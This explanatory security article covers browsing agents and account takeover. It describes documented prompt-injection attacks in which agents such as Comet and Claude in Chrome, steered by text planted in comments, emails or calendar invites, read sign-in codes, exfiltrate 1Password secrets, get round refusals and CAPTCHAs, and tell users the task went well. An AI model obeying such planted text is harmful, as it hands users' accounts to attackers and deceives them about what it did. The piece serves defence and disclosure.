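# Browsing agents, password managers and one-time codes: how account recovery becomes a route to account takeover

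## What does a browsing agent inherit when it works in a logged-in browser?

A browsing agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates for a user. When asked to book a table or sort out an invoice, it uses the same pages and buttons the person would have used. Companies offer these agents as complete browsers, as extensions to an existing browser, and as services that run a browser on a remote computer.

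Most tasks worth delegating need an account, so people let the agent work in a browser where they have already signed in. The agent can then do roughly what they can do there. In an ordinary browser, that includes reading their email and often opening their password manager, either of which can give access to other accounts. Account takeover means that an outsider becomes able to sign in to an account as its owner. A browsing agent adds two ways for this to happen, both using mechanisms that are much older than AI agents. In the inbox route, the agent triggers a sign-in or a password reset and reads the resulting code or link in the user's email. In the vault route, it opens the user's unlocked password manager and reads secrets or changes its settings.

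### Sessions and saved passwords

HTTP, the web's basic protocol, handles each request separately, and nothing in a bare request identifies the user who sent it. When a user signs in, the site's server therefore generates a long random string, records it with the user's account and sends it to the browser as a session cookie. The browser attaches the cookie to every later request to that site, and the server uses it to find the account. While the site accepts these requests as the user's without asking for the password again, the browser is in a logged-in session. A session may last minutes at a bank and months at a webmail provider.

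The cookie works for whoever presents it. A thief who copies it to another machine can often enter the account with no password or second factor, because the site checked both at sign-in and does not check them again. When OpenAI closed its Atlas browser in 2026, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* warned departing users of this risk and told them to treat exported cookie and session files as sensitive data.

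A browsing agent can use a logged-in session without reading the session cookie. When it clicks a button, the browser attaches the cookie as usual, and the server receives a request that looks much like any other from that user. Defences against cookie theft, such as marking a cookie so that scripts in the site's pages cannot read it, therefore don't prevent the agent from using the session. The session still gives the agent less access than the password would, because some sites require the password again before a sensitive change, such as a new email address on the account.

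A password manager keeps the user's passwords in an encrypted store called the vault. The encryption key usually comes from a master password, and the vault is unreadable until the user supplies it. Once the vault is unlocked, the manager's browser extension can decrypt entries on demand until the user or a timer locks it again, often hours later. When a page with a sign-in form loads, the extension compares the page's address with those in the vault and offers to fill in the matching entry. This is a good defence against phishing, because a lookalike site's address won't match, but it doesn't check who or what is operating the browser.

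Besides filling forms, an unlocked vault lets its owner display and copy entries and, in many products, export them all. The owner can do this through the extension or the web vault, which is the same store opened as a web page. Many people also keep card numbers, backup codes and the secrets used for second factors there, even though those factors are supposed to protect them if a password leaks.

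### Codes, links and passkeys

Passwords leak, so sites ask for other proof, either with the password or instead of it. Often this is a one-time code, a short code that works once and expires quickly. Kinds of proof differ in where they appear and in what someone who reads them can do.

| Proof | Where it appears | What a person who reads it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed code | The inbox | Type it into the waiting sign-in page, from anywhere, until it expires |
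| Texted code | The phone, and any computer that mirrors its messages | The same |
| Magic link | The inbox | Open it and be signed in, usually with no password at all |
| Authenticator code | An app on the phone, or the password manager | Use it for about half a minute |
| Passkey | Nowhere: the secret stays in the device or password manager | Nothing, since there is no code to read |

An authenticator code involves no message. At set-up the site and the user's app come to share a secret, usually through a square barcode on the screen. Afterwards both compute the same number independently:

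code = last six digits of truncate(HMAC(secret, ⌊t / 30⌋))

Here t is the time in seconds since the start of 1970, and HMAC is a function that mixes a secret key with a message so that nobody can work out the key from the result. The resulting code, called a time-based one-time password (TOTP), changes every thirty seconds. An attacker who reads one code can use it for about half a minute, but one who reads the stored key can generate every future code, so it matters whether the key is on a separate phone or in the same vault as the password.

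A passkey replaces the shared secret with a pair of cryptographic keys. The user's device creates the pair for one site, gives the site the public key and keeps the private key. At sign-in, the site sends a random challenge, the user typically approves with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device returns a signature that the site checks against the public key. The browser includes the site's true address in what the device signs, so the real site will reject a signature collected on a fake one. An attacker must either get the user's own device or password manager to produce the signature, or find a way into the account that doesn't require a passkey.

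### Why recovery ends in the inbox

Most sites have a recovery flow, a procedure for restoring access to customers who have lost a password or second factor. The site needs another way to recognise the customer, and for most sites the only one on file is the email address the customer gave at registration. Email works in every country, costs almost nothing to use, and needs no staff.

Marta, a hypothetical customer, has forgotten her password at an online shop. She clicks "forgot password" and types her email address. The shop's server generates a long random token, stores it (or a scrambled version of it) with her account, sets it to expire in perhaps an hour, and emails her a link containing it. The page displays a deliberately vague notice that a message is on its way if the account exists. Marta switches to the tab with her inbox, opens the message and clicks the link. The server checks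 that the token matches, has not expired and has not been used, then displays a form for a new password. She types the new password twice. The server replaces the old password, cancels the token and, if the developers were careful, ends all other sessions and emails Marta a notice of the change. She then signs in.

She never needed the old password. The shop checked only that she could read mail sent to her address, and took that as proof of identity. She did everything in two browser tabs, so a browsing agent that can use both tabs can follow the same steps and set the new password itself.

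In an interview for Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, Rishi Bhargava, a co-founder of the identity company Descope, put email first among the things to keep from an agent. He argued that access to the inbox can let an agent reset passwords for "banking, shopping, and other personal accounts". Descope sells login technology, so he has a commercial interest in this concern, but his description holds for most shops, forums, subscriptions and work tools. Banking is his weakest example, because banks commonly also ask for a card number or a code sent to the phone. Accounts with a second factor may still require it after a password reset. Owners locked out of the mailbox itself cannot read a recovery email there, so providers use a phone number or a second address.

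### Three kinds of browsing agent

How much of this an agent inherits depends on whose browser it works in.

An agentic browser is a complete browser with an agent built in. Perplexity's Comet and The Browser Company's Dia are examples, and Google and Microsoft have added AI features to Chrome and Edge, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT Atlas browser*. A newly installed browser holds no sessions, but its makers want users to move their data into it. In its launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (21 October 2025), OpenAI invited users to bring their bookmarks, saved passwords and browsing history. The agent in Atlas could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or access other programs on the computer, but it was designed to work on sites where the user had signed in.

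An extension adds an agent to the user's existing browser. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome and OpenAI's Chrome extension both work this way. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends the extension when a task needs the user's "existing Chrome profile, cookies, signed-in session, open tabs, or Chrome extensions". That list roughly covers what the agent inherits. From the first day, the agent can use every session the user has accumulated, and the same browser contains a password manager's extension, which may be unlocked.

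A remote browser runs on the provider's computers and starts with none of the user's cookies. When OpenAI's cloud browser launched in July 2026, it could not sign in to websites and stopped when it reached a sign-in page, according to that month's edition of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. By August it could sign in. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that the agent pauses while the user types the credentials into a secure form, which passes them to the remote browser without showing them to the model.

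The current edition of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* states that the cloud browser uses none of the open tabs, saved passwords, cookies, extensions or existing sign-ins on the user's device. But the cloud browser keeps its own sessions, and a sign-in there persists for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. If a user signs in to webmail once so that the agent can find a delivery notice, the model can read the mail for as long as that session lasts, even though it never saw the password.

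The agent may not even need a browser to read email. OpenAI lists package tracking "using details from a connected email account" as a sample task, and advises users to choose a connected app over the browser when the app can do the job. An item dated 27 October 2026, shown beside MacRumors' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas Browser Is Shutting Down* (2026), reports a new plugin that lets ChatGPT search, read and send iCloud Mail. With a plugin like this, an agent using a remote browser with an empty cookie store could reach both the target site and the user's inbox, as Marta did with her two tabs. Whether it could then complete a reset depends on the target site, OpenAI's safeguards and what the user approves.

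OpenAI retired Atlas on 9 August 2026, less than ten months after its launch. According to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, James Sun of OpenAI said that getting people to change browsers had proved harder than building the features into the browsers they already used. Atlas's successors are the Chrome extension, the cloud browser and a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app. The desktop app's browser keeps its cookies separate from Chrome's but supports password managers and autofill. For people who use the extension, the agent now works in the Chrome profile where they have been signing in for years.

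After researchers at the security firm Zenity presented attacks on Atlas at the Black Hat conference in August, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had strengthened its protections earlier in the year and that they "extend to the browser capabilities in the new ChatGPT app", The Indian Express reported. In the quoted statement, the spokesperson does not mention the Chrome extension or give any measurements to support the company's claim.

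### Instructions in the page

An agent with access to someone's accounts is more worrying because language models do not reliably take instructions only from that person. A model receives the user's request and the contents of the page together, as one long stretch of text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to obey only the user, but this training produces a strong tendency that no code guarantees.

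In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. The attack is called indirect because the attacker doesn't type the instructions into the conversation or touch the user's computer. The text can be in a web page, an email, a calendar invitation, or a comment on a reputable site that the attacker doesn't own. OpenAI acknowledged in its Atlas announcement that such instructions could lead the agent to steal data from logged-in sites or take actions the user never intended, and that its safeguards would not stop every attack.

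Browsers already enforce the same-origin policy, which is meant to keep a hostile page from reading the user's mail. It stops code from one origin (the combination of protocol, host name and port, so in practice roughly one site) from reading what another origin returns. Without this policy, any open page could run a script that fetched the inbox with the user's own cookie and sent the contents elsewhere. The browser may still send certain requests across sites, but it doesn't let the script read the responses.

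The same-origin policy restricts code in web pages, but a browsing agent acts as the user, who can carry information between sites, for example by copying a code from a mail tab to a shop tab. An agent needs the same ability to be useful. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib got Comet to pass on a one-time code from a logged-in Gmail account, and concluded that the policy becomes "effectively useless" once an assistant follows instructions from a page. They work for Brave, which was building its own browsing agent, but the argument does not depend on whose browser it is. The policy still stops a script on a hostile page from reading the inbox. The agent can read it, though, and if it can also post a comment, send a message or load an address the attacker chooses, it can deliver what it read to the attacker.

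### How many people grant the access

There is little data on how much access people give agents. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* quotes a 2026 consumer survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, in which 36% had given agents access to their email, 33% to web browsers, 31% to messaging apps, 29% to cloud storage and 27% to calendars. Health apps (23%) and financial accounts (20%) came last. TechRadar does not report whether these are shares of all consumers or only of those who use agents. If they cover only users, the shares of the public would be far smaller. Menlo also has ties to the AI industry. The web page of its companion report on business spending, Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), carries a banner congratulating Anthropic on its stock market flotation "from your partners at Menlo Ventures".

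Other evidence suggests that people are more cautious. National Law Review's *AI Agents Need More Than Curiosity* cites a Pew Research Center finding that 51% of Americans had avoided AI chatbots, with privacy a leading reason. It also mentions surveys suggesting that people are reluctant to let agents read email or move money. Menlo's percentages are best taken as a sign that the practice exists on some scale, not as a measure of how common it is.

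The relative figures in Menlo's survey may be more informative than the absolute ones. Respondents were nearly twice as likely to have given an agent access to their email as to their financial accounts. Yet giving an agent access to an inbox comes close to giving it access to any account whose password can be reset by email. The difference makes sense if people think of an inbox only as a collection of messages.

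## How can an agent that reads the inbox take over other accounts?

Marta reset her shop password in two browser tabs, and the only secret she needed was in her email. Suppose she now runs a browsing agent in the same browser, where she is also signed in to her webmail. An attacker who wants her shop account has to get the agent to read a piece of text. If the agent follows the instructions in that text, taking over the account through her inbox takes about six steps, some of which the attacker can carry out from another computer.

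1. The agent reads the planted text. Marta has asked for something ordinary, such as a summary of a page or of her latest emails, and the text is part of what the agent loads. The attacker needed no special access to put it there. The site's logs show Marta's browser opening a page.

2. The agent learns which email address Marta uses. It can find the address on an account settings page, using her session at that site, and the server records a customer looking at her own details. An attacker who planted the text in an email to Marta already has the address and can skip this step.

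3. The agent or the attacker asks the shop for a sign-in code or a password reset. This takes nobody's authority. The form has to work for people who can't sign in, so it accepts an address from anyone, and shops get such requests all day from customers who have forgotten their passwords.

4. The agent opens Marta's mailbox. It uses her mail session, so the mail provider receives a request from her usual computer and her usual network, with no new sign-in to check.

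5. The agent reads the code or link. It is still using her mail session, and people constantly open messages that arrived a few seconds ago.

6. The agent enters the code itself or sends it to the attacker. The shop accepts the code from whoever presents it. If the agent enters it in Marta's browser and sets a password that the attacker chose, the shop's server recognises a familiar device. If the attacker enters it elsewhere, the device will be new to the shop, but a customer who has just bought a phone looks the same. To send the code out, the agent needs some further channel, such as a comment posted from one of Marta's other accounts.

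The attacker doesn't need to break into the shop or the mail provider, because their servers apply their rules correctly to requests that carry valid proof. Company security filters also have trouble catching the attacker's email. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, points out that a web filter will rate such an email as benign because it is harmless to a human reader.

### A comment on Reddit

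Chaikin and Sahib's demonstration on Comet went through all six steps. They hid instructions behind a spoiler tag in a comment on a Reddit post. A user opened the post in Comet, clicked the button to summarize the page, and did nothing else.

The agent copied the email address from the user's Perplexity account page and used it to start a new sign-in, which made Perplexity email a one-time code. It then opened Gmail, where the user was already signed in, read the code, and replied to the Reddit comment with both the address and the code. Anyone reading the thread could then sign in to the user's Perplexity account while the code was still valid.

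The agent used the user's sessions at Perplexity, Gmail and Reddit, which the attacker had no access to. The attack did not involve a password reset, because Perplexity required only an emailed code to sign in. Chaikin and Sahib show that the attack was possible in a real product, but they present one demonstration and do not report the number of attempts, so it is unclear how reliably an attacker could have used it.

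The researchers reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and released a first fix, but a retest on 28 July showed that the fix was incomplete. On 11 August the researchers gave a week's notice of publication, and their final test on 13 August suggested that the flaw was fixed. They published on 20 August. Later tests showed that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack, so the researchers reported it again and added a note to their post.

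The following week, Perplexity's head of communications, Jesse Dwyer, told TechCrunch that the company had fixed the vulnerability (*Anthropic launches a Claude AI agent that lives in Chrome*). Both statements could be narrowly true if the original comment had stopped working but variations on it still succeeded.

### Five routes to the same mailbox

An earlier audit makes that reading plausible. Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test Comet's AI features before the browser launched. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published in February 2026, describes work from April 2025, three months before Brave's report.

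The testers built five working attacks. In each, a user asked for a summary of a page that the attacker controlled, and the contents of the user's Gmail ended up on the attacker's server. The attacks differed mainly in how the testers disguised the planted text: as guidance on how to summarise the page, a security check, a message from the system, or a message from the user. Several combined two of these disguises. One used two pages, with text on the second relying on supposed permission given on the first.

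Trail of Bits accessed the mailbox but did not request any codes. Reading the mail is the hard part of taking over other accounts through an inbox, because anybody can ask a shop to send a reset message, and an agent that will give an attacker the whole inbox will also give them the message containing the code.

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, credits the audit with helping the company find and close these gaps before launch, but Chaikin and Sahib still got into Gmail in July. They traced their attack to Comet passing page text to the model without separating it from the user's request, a weakness that attackers can exploit with many different texts. The auditors found that a trivial change in wording decided whether one of their attacks worked. The results are therefore hard to generalise, because a vendor that has blocked one text may not block the next, and a text that worked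 in one test may fail in another.

### One email, three accounts

Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack that takes the inbox route further, against an extension in the user's own Chrome. Zenity's researchers presented the work at Black Hat on 5 August 2026. The user had installed Anthropic's extension and signed in to Gmail in the same browser. The inbox contained an email from the attacker that looked like a friendly invitation to coffee. The attack began when the user asked Claude to "summarize my last emails", and the user did not have to open the attacker's email. Press accounts call this a zero-click attack, which is accurate in that the user clicks on nothing the attacker sent, but the user still has to ask for a summary.

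In Brave's demonstration, the model navigated from site to site and could have refused at any point. Zenity's attack needed the model's cooperation only at the start. Claude in Chrome included a tool for running code inside an open web page, and the planted text led Claude to use it to load a program written by the attacker. Claude refused code that looked openly harmful, but Zenity found a way around the refusals. The loaded program, which had no training to refuse harmful actions, then carried out the rest of the attack.

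The program ran with the user's session, so it could fetch messages as Gmail's own code does. The same-origin policy did not block it, because the browser was running the attacker's code inside Gmail's own page. Zenity used this access to copy the inbox to its own server. In another version, Zenity shared every file in the user's Google Drive with an account it controlled, and changing the password would not undo the sharing. Meanwhile, Claude delivered the summary the user had asked for.

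Zenity Labs' *Account Takeover via Claude in Chrome* describes how researchers used inbox access to carry out three account takeovers. In each one, someone starts a sign-in or reset, the agent watches Gmail for the message, and someone uses the message's contents to finish the sign-in or reset.

| Account | Who starts the procedure | What arrives in Gmail | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | A second copy of Claude, run by the attacker | A sign-in code | The attacker signs in from another browser |
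| X | The attacker's program in the user's browser | A password reset code | The attacker sets a new password and gets a session |
| Claude.ai | The attacker's program, on the sign-in page in the user's browser | A magic link | The program submits the secret in the link, and the attacker gets a session |

In the Slack variant, the program in the user's browser sent the user's email address to the attacker's server, where another copy of Claude filled in Slack's sign-in form. The form included a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep programs out. Claude normally declines to solve these, but Zenity persuaded it to solve this one. Slack then emailed a code to the user. The program found the code in Gmail and sent it to the server, and the attacker typed it in. The attacker could now read the user's Slack history and write to colleagues in the user's name. The user's own access continued as before, so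 the user would have noticed nothing wrong.

The takeover of X used a password reset, which is more noticeable because the owner's old password stops working. The owner still has the mailbox and can request another reset, but the attacker may be able to prevent this by first changing the account's email address, so that all future recovery messages go elsewhere. An attacker who has just set the password can make that change on any site that asks only for the password.

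Claude.ai has no passwords and signs people in with an emailed magic link. The program read the link in the mailbox and used the secret inside it without opening the link as a user would. Claude.ai also checks for automated sign-ins with a Google service that scores how a visitor behaves in the browser. That check did not stop the attack, which ran on the real sign-in page in the user's own browser.

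Zenity considers this the most damaging of the three takeovers. The attacker gets the user's past conversations, uploaded files and access to any services connected to Claude, which may include Gmail, Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. An attacker who first reached the mailbox through the user's browser could still reach it through the Claude.ai account after the user closed the browser.

According to Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, the attack also worked in the extension's "ask before acting" mode. The same overview describes the takeover of a 1Password account through Comet, an example of the route through the password vault.

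### What Anthropic did about it

Zenity sent Anthropic two reports through HackerOne, a platform that handles vulnerability reports for companies. The first, dated 27 December 2025, described how an email could make the extension run an attacker's code. Anthropic's programme closed it a month later as "informative", a label for reports that are useful but need no immediate fix. The second, dated 12 January 2026, showed that the same weakness led to account takeover. HackerOne closed it the next day as a duplicate of the December report, and on 27 January Anthropic replied that it was not eligible for the disclosure programme.

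Zenity's post states that the vulnerabilities "persist to this day", and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also described them as unpatched when the research came out in August. Other vendors besides Anthropic left reports open. SC Media reported from the conference that Google was the only one of the five companies to patch everything Zenity had sent it. The others replied that they could not reproduce some flaws, had seen them before or did not think them worth fixing.

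Three weeks after the talk, Anthropic moved the extension from a pilot to general release. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes further training against planted instructions, probes that scan web content for them before Claude acts, and a classifier that compares each action with what the user asked for and blocks any that don't match. These model-based safeguards depend on a model recognising something harmful. In Anthropic's own tests, they stopped nearly every attack on its recent models.

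The announcement does not mention Zenity's attack. A classifier that works as described might well stop it, since a request to summarise emails gives no reason to load an outside program. But Zenity designed the program to look harmless to a model, and neither company reports a retest against the new safeguards. Each company also has a commercial interest. Zenity sells security products for AI agents and, according to CTech, announced a $125 million funding round in the week of the talk. Its posts are detailed enough for another team to check the mechanism, but they give no success rate for the planted email.

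### Why a second code in the same inbox does not help

SC Media's report adds that the agent could get into accounts protected by multi-factor authentication by waiting for the emailed passcode. A second factor is useful when getting the first doesn't also give someone the second. Emailed codes therefore protect Marta from a thief who bought her password from a leaked database but has never seen her mail. A thief who can read her mail can reset her password and get the code from the same mailbox.

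Invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose that over some period an attacker has a 1% chance of learning Marta's shop password from a leak and, independently, a 1% chance of being able to read her mailbox. If the shop asks only for a password and resets it by email, either event is enough:

P(takeover) = 1 − (0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 2%

Now the shop adds an emailed code at every sign-in. A leaked password alone no longer works, but a readable mailbox supplies both the reset and the code:

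P(takeover) = P(mailbox) = 1%

The emailed code removes the risk from leaked passwords but doesn't reduce the risk that an attacker gets in through the mailbox. If the password and the code were independent, with no reset by email, an attacker would need both a leaked password and access to the mailbox, and the chance would be 0.01%. A browsing agent with access to Marta's mail makes it more likely that an attacker can read it.

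Zenity's results do not cover every kind of second factor. Slack and Claude.ai required only an emailed message to sign in, and Zenity's posts do not describe an X account with any protection beyond email. The posts also do not show the agent getting past a passkey or an authenticator code on a separate phone.

### What the route requires

To take over an account through the inbox, an attacker needs the agent to read planted text and follow the instructions in it. The user must have a mail session open in the agent's browser or have otherwise connected the mailbox to the agent. The target account must accept something in that mailbox, such as a one-time code, as sufficient proof of identity. The attacker also needs a way to receive the code, or an agent that will complete the takeover itself.

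The mail session is the easiest of these for a user to remove. If someone reads mail only in a phone app and has not connected the mailbox to the agent, the agent can't open it. Planted text might still cause trouble on other sites where the user has signed in, but the agent couldn't see a reset message. The route also fails, or at least stalls, when a site requires proof that never passes through the inbox.

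Codes expire within minutes, and the attacker can't control when Marta will next ask for a summary, which makes the attack hard to time. In Brave's version, the code appeared on a public page whenever the user happened to click, so the attacker had to be watching the thread. Zenity removed this difficulty in the Slack variant by having the server request a code only after the program started running and contacted it.

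Bot checks can block the request for a code, although for Zenity they mostly caused delays. The model may also refuse, and the risk depends heavily on how often it does. But an attacker can send many emails for almost nothing and needs only one to succeed.

The user may also notice the attack. Marta could see a sign-in code she never requested, and many shops send a notice when a password changes. But both messages arrive in the mailbox the agent is summarising, and a user who relies on the summary may not look at the originals until the code has been used.

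### Use by real attackers

There appears to be no public record of a criminal taking over an account this way. Several teams have looked for instructions planted outside research settings and have found only cruder ones.

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The search covered 2–3 billion pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's researchers as saying that most of the injections came from individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks and did not use the advanced methods in recent research. But malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

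Security companies report more purposeful attempts. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists instructions planted on live sites to commit financial fraud, destroy data, steal the keys that programs use to access online services, or make AI systems unusable. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, observed planted text meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. Neither report describes the theft of sign-in codes from an inbox. Models also ignored most of the planted text in the tests in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026). Compliance reached at most 8%, among smaller models.

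These findings are weaker evidence about the inbox route than they look. A crawl of public pages cannot include a private email like the one Zenity sent, and Google left social media for a later study, so the crawl probably missed threads like the one Brave used. A successful takeover would also be hard to recognise afterwards, because the shop's records would show a routine reset completed with a valid code, and the victim might reasonably blame phishing.

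Attackers want the accounts and already have other ways of getting into them. *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* (James, 2026) reports that Anthropic automatically signed users out in September 2026 because malware had apparently been copying active login sessions from their computers. That method requires malware on the victim's machine, whereas Zenity's required an email and a user who asked for a summary.

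## How can an agent reach a password manager, and what can it take?

Passwords taken from a vault work until their owner changes them, whereas the codes an attacker takes from an inbox soon expire. One vault may also hold the passwords for every account a person has.

Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes how a calendar invitation led Perplexity's Comet browser into a user's 1Password vault and then let an attacker take over the whole account. Zenity reported the attack to both companies on 3 November 2025 and published in March 2026, when SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (2026) covered the research. The researchers picked this pair because the companies had announced a partnership in September 2025 that brought 1Password's extension into Comet to make signing in to sites smoother while the agent worked.

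### Two secrets against an outsider

1Password derives the vault's key from the master password, which it calls the account password, and a second ingredient, the Secret Key, a random string that the user's own device generates and stores. In simplified form:

vault key = f(account password, Secret Key)

According to 1Password's *Account password and Secret Key*, the Secret Key is meant to protect encrypted data if a thief copies it from 1Password's servers and tries to guess the account password. The servers store neither the password nor the Secret Key.

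Invented numbers show how much this helps. Suppose Marta chose one of the ten billion likeliest passwords, and the thief can test 10,000 guesses a second. If the password were the only secret, the thief would get through the whole list in

10¹⁰ / 10⁴ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days.

If the Secret Key has 128 random bits, the thief must try every password with every possible key:

(10¹⁰ × 2¹²⁸) / 10⁴ ≈ 3 × 10⁴⁴ seconds.

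The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

The Secret Key also protects Marta if she types her account password into a fake site. Signing in on a new device requires both the key and the password, so an attacker who has only the password can't sign in on their own computer.

This protection makes recovery harder, because 1Password can't look up a lost Secret Key or email Marta a reset link as her shop did. Instead, it gives her an Emergency Kit, a document with the account's email address and Secret Key, to keep somewhere safe.

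1Password designed the password and Secret Key to keep strangers from signing in as Marta. They don't hinder an agent in her browser, because she has already typed the password, her computer already has the Secret Key, and the extension can decrypt her entries.

### How the web vault opens without a password

The web vault suits an agent well because it is an ordinary web page with a search box and buttons, but the first sign-in is laborious. mtoboll, a customer writing on 1Password's forum, had to enter an email address, Secret Key, password and second factor. After that, the unlocked extension signed the customer in whenever they reached the sign-in page.

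According to 1Password's explanation of this automatic sign-in, the sign-in page sends the extension a message requesting authentication details. The extension checks that the message comes from an address 1Password controls, then provides the details. This check doesn't show whether the user or an agent opened the page.

Automatic sign-in works only while the extension is unlocked, and Zenity found that it stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default. 1Password lists the same period for the "Balanced" preset on Mac and Windows in its instructions for business administrators. The "Strict" preset locks the vault whenever it is not in use, and the "Convenient" preset locks it when the device locks.

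Shortening the idle timer gives limited protection because, according to 1Password, the timer counts minutes without keyboard, mouse or trackpad activity anywhere on the computer. If Marta gives Comet a task and keeps writing in another program, her typing keeps the vault unlocked for the agent. Quitting the browser always locks the extension, but it would also stop the agent.

### One invitation, one password

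In Zenity's first demonstration, the attacker sends the user a calendar invitation that looks like an ordinary meeting at the top but has planted text further down in the description. The user does nothing except ask Comet to deal with the meeting.

Comet works in a side panel, so the calendar stays on the screen. The agent goes to the web vault, where the extension signs it in. It searches for a login, opens the entry and clicks to reveal the masked password. Then it loads an address on the attacker's server, with the username and password written into the address. Servers routinely log requested addresses, so the attacker only has to read the log. The agent returns to the calendar and reports that the task is done.

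In Brave's attack on the same browser, the agent needed the user's Reddit account to send out the stolen code. In this attack, it only needed to open a web page, which every browsing agent must be able to do.

As with its attack on Claude in Chrome, Zenity gives no success rate, and it tailored the planted text to the way Comet represents pages. Coverage such as The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* repeats Zenity's account without testing the attack. Perplexity and 1Password provide better support. Perplexity acknowledged the vulnerability, and 1Password agrees in its advisory that an agent could sign in to the web vault through an unlocked extension, view or edit entries and change settings.

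### The Emergency Kit as a way in

The second demonstration starts with the same kind of invitation but targets the 1Password account itself. The agent opens the account settings and begins a password change. The form requires the current password, a common defence against someone who finds a computer unlocked. The agent has the extension fill it in, then sets a new password that the attacker chose.

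After a password change, 1Password prompts the user to download an Emergency Kit. The agent takes the email address and the full Secret Key from it and sends them to the attacker the same way as before. Comet again reports that all went well.

The attacker now has the email address, the Secret Key and the password, which are enough to sign in on a new device if the account has no second factor. Zenity says the change also locks the owner out.

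Both safeguards on this path failed because an agent could use what was meant for the owner. The form requires the current password as proof that the owner is at the keyboard, but if the owner keeps the 1Password password in 1Password, an agent can fill it in with a click, just as the owner can. The Emergency Kit, like the reset email from Marta's shop, has to work for an owner who has lost other ways of getting in, so it also works for anyone else who reads it.

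A takeover is much worse than a leaked password because it outlasts the agent's session, so closing Comet or locking the extension no longer helps. The attacker can read every entry, including notes and recovery codes, and export them with 1Password's own tools. If Marta keeps authenticator keys in the vault, the attacker's copy of 1Password will also generate her codes from then on.

### What limits the damage

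If the 1Password account has multi-factor authentication, Zenity writes, the agent could still change the password and send out the Secret Key, but the attacker could not sign in and complete the takeover without the second factor. This protection presumably works only if the second factor is outside the vault. Even then, the password change would leave the owner with an account password they don't know.

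Single sign-on, in which employees sign in through their employer's identity system, blocks the takeover earlier. Zenity notes that with this setup a user could not reset the password without an administrator's approval, so the agent couldn't either. 1Password also lets business administrators decide whether staff can download an Emergency Kit.

Neither measure prevents the first attack, because the agent reads the entries in a session that has already passed every check, including any second factor on the 1Password account. A second factor on the shop account would still help, provided the agent can't read the code in the vault or the inbox.

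*Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen, 2026), from 1Password, lists several limits on access to saved entries. The extension fills a login only on a site that matches the address saved with it. It fills or opens one item at a time and has no command to export everything. Once locked, it does nothing until the user unlocks it.

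Ordinary program code enforces these limits, whatever the model decides. But the first two apply to the extension, and Zenity's agent used the extension mainly to get into the web vault. There it could display a password without filling it anywhere, so the rule about matching sites didn't apply. When the agent did need the extension to fill something, it was on 1Password's own settings page, where the address matched, so the rule allowed it.

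The lack of a bulk export also matters less in the web vault, because an agent can open entries one after another. If each took half a minute (an invented figure), it could open 960 in eight hours. Zenity leaked only one login in its demonstration, though it argues the same method would work for more. A long run would give the model more chances to refuse and the user more time to notice. An attacker who reaches the second stage doesn't need the agent to copy anything, because control of the account gives access to the whole vault.

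Hall and Sen also write, correctly, that an agent's access stays within the constraints of the existing session. But once the agent has sent an attacker a new password and the Secret Key, those constraints don't apply to the attacker.

### When the owner makes the click

The extension's limits worked better against an attack that Marek Tóth, an independent security researcher, presented in August 2025. The attack did not involve an AI agent. Tóth tried it on eleven widely used password managers, according to the abstract of his talk, DEF CON's *Browser Extension Clickjacking* (2025).

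Password managers often place their autofill menu inside the web page, next to the form. A malicious page can hide this menu behind something people click without thinking, such as a cookie notice. When the user tries to dismiss the notice, the click lands on the hidden menu, and the extension fills in data that the page can read. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Tóth as saying that a single click on an attacker's site could expose card details, personal data and logins, including authenticator codes.

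1Password replied that a click could expose at most one matching item. A login fills only on its own site, so the attacker must also have compromised that site. This makes the attack harder, but by default 1Password also offers a saved login on the site's other subdomains, so compromising one badly maintained subdomain could be enough. Koo also warned, in a note on the flaw for the CERT Coordination Center, which handles vulnerability reports, that clickjacking can occur on trusted sites that have been compromised.

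| | Clickjacking | Agent in the web vault |
|---|---|---|
| Who clicks | The owner, who doesn't see the menu | The agent, following planted text |
| Where | A page the attacker controls | 1Password's own site |
| Which logins | Only those that match the page | Any in the vault |
| How much | One item per click | One entry after another, or the whole account |
| Authenticator codes | One code, valid for 30 seconds | Every future code, once the attacker has the account |

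Both attacks work because a password manager treats a click as the user's decision. 1Password states that it never fills anything without the user's input, and that responsibility for an item's security passes to the user once they decide to fill it. In clickjacking, the user clicks without having decided to fill anything. In Zenity's second demonstration, the agent acted without any click from the user, and the extension treated the agent's action as the user's.

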